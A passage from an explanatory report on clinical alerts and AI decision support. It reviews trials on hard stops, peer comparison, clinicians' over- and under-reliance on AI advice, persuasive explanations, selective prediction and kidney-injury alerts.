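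During the trial, the peer comparison emails reduced inappropriate prescribing slightly less than written justifications did, but the difference was too small to show which worked better. Peer comparison was the only one of the three measures whose benefit was still significant a year after it ended, although inappropriate prescribing had risen again by then. Perhaps doctors who learned that they prescribed too much changed their general approach, while those who had to write justifications were only responding to the prompt.

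Ranking doctors requires a good measure of performance. An antibiotic for a common cold is nearly always a mistake, so a doctor can improve their ranking only by prescribing better or by changing the recorded diagnosis. A hospital that ranked doctors by override rate would reward those who accepted bad advice. Penda's ranking had a milder form of this problem, since clinicians could improve their position by editing their notes. Penda also coached its clinicians, but its results don't show the effect of coaching alone.

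### Which features have the strongest evidence?

The features below are ranked by how sure we can be that they change what people do, not by whether their benefits outweigh their harms. Hard stops therefore come second despite the harm in the Pennsylvania trial. Their effect on orders was too large to be due to chance, and most direct comparisons with soft stops are consistent with it. Identity checks come first because their trial was much larger and two other hospital projects had similar results.

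| Rank | Feature | Best evidence | Measured effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typing the patient's identity | Randomised trial, 4,028 clinicians | 40% lower odds of a wrong-patient order | 6.6 seconds per session |
| 2 | Hard stop | Randomised trial, 1,971 clinicians | Reorders fell from 86.5% to 43% | Delayed or missing treatment |
| 3 | Written justification | Randomised trial, 47 practices | Extra fall of 7.0 points in inappropriate prescribing | No clear benefit a year after it ended |
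| 4 | Peer comparison | Same trial | Extra fall of 5.2 points in inappropriate prescribing | Needs a sound measure of performance |
| 5 | Patient photographs | Non-randomised study, 2.6 million orders | Fewer wrong-patient orders | Prevents only one kind of error |
| 6 | Alerts to pharmacists | Comparison across 22 studies | 62% acceptance without pop-ups, 39% with them | Pharmacists' time |
| 7 | Better-targeted alerts | Analysis of past alerts | 9.3% fewer alerts, effect on users unknown | May remove warnings that users wrongly ignore |
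| 8 | Severity levels and in-line messages | Comparisons between hospitals | Unclear | Users may still lose interest |

The features at the bottom of the table may work better than their position suggests, because they mostly haven't been tested fairly. A hospital could run such a test at fairly low cost by randomly showing some doctors a warning as a pop-up and others the same warning beneath the order.

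## Does following the step lead to better decisions?

Following a mandatory step improves a decision only if the advice is right or the user can tell that it is wrong. In experiments, doctors acted on worthless AI classifications and sometimes replaced correct answers with incorrect ones. In a trial at six US hospitals, kidney alerts changed the care patients received without improving their outcomes, and at two of the hospitals more patients died with the alerts than without them. Some mandatory steps are still worth having, especially where a mistake is rare but severe.

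### Same compliance, different results

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance". An acceptance rate can't be used to tell them apart because it doesn't measure whether the advice was correct.

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. A user decides wrongly by rejecting correct advice or accepting incorrect advice.

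| Users | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | Acceptance rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 8 |
| Indiscriminate | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 32 |
| Fully compliant | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 20 |

A manager who saw only the acceptance rate would think the first two groups were equally good. If the manager pushed everyone to comply fully, the indiscriminate users would make 12 fewer mistakes and the discerning users would make 12 more.

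### Measuring appropriate reliance

Like Nagendran and colleagues, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, compare users' answers before and after they see the advice. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. Two existing measures use only the cases where following or rejecting the advice could change the result:

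- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice
- relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ all correct first answers that met incorrect advice

A perfect user would score 100% on both. Someone who always followed the tool's advice would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

Campagner and colleagues applied a wider set of measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' final answers agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time, but the AI often had much less influence than this suggests. In the MRI study, the odds of a clinician keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice were about seven times the odds of correcting it.

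In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the two simpler measures in a test of 46 dermatology physicians. The physicians answered exam-style questions and could revise each answer after seeing one from CORA, a language-model tool that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They corrected 110 of 171 initially wrong answers after seeing correct advice (64%), and kept 31 of 48 initially correct answers after seeing incorrect advice (65%). The second figure is imprecise because so few cases qualified, a weakness of these measures that Campagner's team also points out.

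Consulting CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, six of them after correct advice. They would have done better by always accepting CORA's answer, since the study's figures imply that it was right 87.5% of the time. But some of the questions may have been in the model's training data. CORA was right only 62% of the time on free-text questions about newer case reports when it used a Llama 4 model, the kind used in the test, although free-text questions are probably harder.

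CORA's citations seem to have made both its good and bad advice more convincing. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of its sources supported its advice, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. When CORA was right, physicians corrected their mistakes 34% of the time when they saw no support in its sources and 77% of the time when they saw some. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, since physicians who already found CORA's advice convincing might have been more likely to think its sources supported it.

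### Following a meaningless label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors discover that an AI tool is wrong when they can see how their patients fare. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians, who each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients. The researchers told them that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

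| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High-sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low-sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's effectiveness for "high-sensitivity" patients, as rated by physicians (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| The same for "low-sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
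| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician left about ten more patients untreated in the "low-sensitivity" group than in the other group. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, the false label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician. In the second experiment, the physicians attributed a large benefit to an ineffective drug.

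The physicians had less evidence against the label than it may seem, because each treated only about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other in the first experiment. With so few patients, a gap of 15 percentage points between the two recovery rates would not have been unusual by chance. They had better evidence that the second drug was useless, because they could compare all the treated patients with all the untreated ones. But in both experiments, their ratings for "high-sensitivity" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps many physicians rated how often treated patients recovered without considering how often untreated patients did.

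Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be sensible when one knows nothing else about a disease. A doctor with a real patient would have a medical history and an examination to compare with the classification. The experiments therefore show that physicians can fail to learn from outcomes, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

### When explanations are too persuasive

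Designers often add explanations to help users judge whether to trust an AI's advice, but an explanation can also make wrong advice seem right. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Everyone saw an AI's suggestion, which was right for 10 of the 12 images, and the AI's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation by a language model. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

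When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with the language model's explanation and by 8.6 points with the suggestion alone. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and by 14.6 points with the suggestion alone. The explanations still helped on average because the AI was right five times out of six. If the same gains and losses applied to a tool that was right half the time, accuracy would fall by about 3.9 points with the explanation and 3.0 points without it.

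In a second experiment, wrong suggestions had little effect on the 153 primary care physicians, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient. However, these physicians had a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so wrong suggestions could not lower their accuracy much. Medical students deferred to the AI more often on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise protects people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* is more cautious than the paper, describing an effect that fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

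Other experiments conflict on whether explanations help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the prediction already followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

By contrast, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People agreed with 89% of correct predictions when they saw a language model's explanation, and with 63% when they saw the prediction alone. When the prediction was wrong, they reached the right answer 48% of the time with an explanation and 28% without one.

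The difference may arise because an LSAT reader can check each step of an explanation against the text of the question, while someone without medical training can't easily check whether a mole's border is irregular enough to matter. This would fit the alarm experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which people responded to alarms more sensibly when they could verify them.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

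Users might judge advice more independently if they had to commit to an answer first. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that force people to think, including this one, reduced over-reliance compared with explaining the AI's advice. Vara's safety net for mammograms already does something similar by having the radiologist read the scan before any prompt appears.

To test whether the order matters, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to answer before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. Everyone answered twice. People who answered first could revise after seeing the suggestion, while those who saw the suggestion first reconsidered without it. Final accuracy was about the same for both orders, among the public and among physicians.

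Seeing the suggestion first did seem to make more people fully deferential, meaning that they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. Their share rose by about 8 percentage points among the public, which could be due to chance, and by 19 points among physicians who read a language model's explanation. Xu and colleagues call their results "clear evidence" for letting people decide first, which seems too strong because final accuracy hardly differed.

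"Fully deferential" is also a crude label, because each person saw only about two images with a wrong suggestion, and someone who was bad at the task could get both wrong while ignoring the AI. This may partly explain why members of the public with this label were less accurate before they saw any advice (66% versus 73% for the rest). But if weaker diagnosticians do defer more, discouraging deference could take help away from the people who need it most.

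Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a variation in which users first give their own hypothesis and the AI then suggests others. This might suit a diagnosis that takes several minutes, but it would be hard to justify for every routine prescription, where a second decision could take longer than the first.

### Withholding doubtful advice

A tool could also withhold a prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. In the study, 259 clinicians treated written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, a combination of these, or none. Clinicians treated three patients without AI, then six more with an AI that either showed all its predictions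 or replaced the harmful ones with the message "the model defers to you".

The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's predictions were potentially harmful.

| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
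| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the rise in unnecessary treatment but not the rise in missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction about a condition to mean that the patient didn't have it, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. If so, this was a form of automation bias.

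Every clinician treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness or haste could also have raised the number of missed treatments in both later groups. The comparison between those two groups is more reliable because assignment was random, and their missed-treatment rates were almost identical.

The experiment also favoured withholding, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real tool would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. Practice may prevent some of the harm. Among the 78 clinicians who had used decision support before, the rate of missed treatment was 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the others. But Jabbour and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians.

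### Showing how reliable the advice is

A tool can show how likely its advice is to be right instead of hiding doubtful advice. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the model's predicted probability for its answer agreed with correct predictions 7.5 percentage points less often than people who saw the prediction alone. They also reached the right answer 7.5 points more often when the prediction was incorrect.

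People shown the probabilities became warier of all the advice without getting better at telling when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 47%, compared with 48.5% for people who didn't see the probabilities. Judging by the published figures, the model was right 60% of the time, so both groups would have done better by accepting every answer. People who read the language model's explanations scored 72.5%, more than they could have by accepting every answer.

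A trial listed by Syfrah is designed to test two signals together. Physicians will see ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, followed by a colour showing its confidence in each recommendation. Three of the six recommendations contain deliberate, clinically significant errors, so the trial can measure whether the signals help physicians reject bad advice. It will also need to measure whether they still accept good advice.

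### Kidney alerts that changed care but not outcomes

Even correct advice may not help the patient. Penda's trial in Kenya found better notes but no clear fall in treatment failures, and the sepsis studies left the effect on deaths uncertain. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial, with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood, and doctors often miss it because it causes no symptoms of its own.

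For a random half of the patients, a pop-up appeared whenever someone who could place orders opened the record. The pop-up offered to add kidney injury to the patient's problem list and linked to a set of low-risk tests. Clinicians could silence it for 48 hours by agreeing or disagreeing that the patient had the condition. For the other patients, the alert ran in the background and clinicians did not see it.

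| Result | With alert | Without alert |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury recorded in the problem list | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Intravenous fluids ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test ordered within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |

The relative risk of the main outcome (last row) was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so a large benefit is unlikely. This may be because the alert changed care only slightly, or because doctors had no proven treatment for the injury. Wilson and colleagues warned that an alert for such a condition might prompt unnecessary or even harmful care.

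At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with the alert died within 14 days (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without it (8.6%). If the alert caused the whole difference, it led to about 27 deaths. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with the alert, but that difference could be due to chance.

The difference in deaths is a good reason to track mortality when introducing such an alert, but it does not prove that the alert caused the extra deaths. The difference is too large to dismiss, and before the alerts began at either of the two hospitals, the researchers had already planned to compare individual hospitals. But they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and comparisons chosen that way often produce false patterns. The extra tests and treatments they measured did not appear to explain the deaths either.

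Later evidence also suggests that kidney alerts change care more reliably than they save lives. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Doctors who received alerts consulted kidney specialists more often and prescribed fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. The relative risk of death with alerts was 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03). More patients received dialysis, which could mean either better or unnecessary treatment.

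Kidney injuries were 15% less likely to get worse when the alert came with recommendations for care, whereas alerts alone showed no such benefit. This makes sense, because a doctor told of a problem also needs to know what to do about it. However, some of these studies were not randomised. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better outcomes for patients, while the randomised trials were less favourable.

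### Why require a step anyway?

The strongest reason to require a warning or consultation step is to prevent rare but severe mistakes, a benefit that an ordinary trial could easily miss. If a pop-up prevented one death per 10,000 patients in a group where 2% would otherwise die, researchers would need about 30 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the pop-up took ten seconds per patient, it would use about 28 hours of staff time for each death prevented, which seems well worth it.

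The same trial would also miss rare harms. If the pop-up delayed a vital drug and one patient in 10,000 died as a result, the pop-up would have no net benefit. This is a realistic concern because the hard stop in Pennsylvania delayed or blocked drugs that some patients needed. It is less serious when users can get past the warning quickly.

Another reason to require a step is accountability, because the step can leave a record of who saw the advice and what they did next. Journalists could report Cigna's 1.2-second reviews because Cigna had recorded the times. But an organisation can also use the record to blame someone who had no realistic chance of catching the mistake. A doctor who had only an AI's label, like the physicians in the sensitivity experiments, could sign for every decision without being able to tell which labels were wrong.

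People may also learn from the advice, as Penda's clinicians seem to have done when they began to trigger fewer red alerts. The physicians in the sensitivity experiments learned much less from 60 outcomes, possibly because nobody pointed out the pattern. Organisations can learn too if somebody examines the overrides, as the pharmacists at Leuven did.
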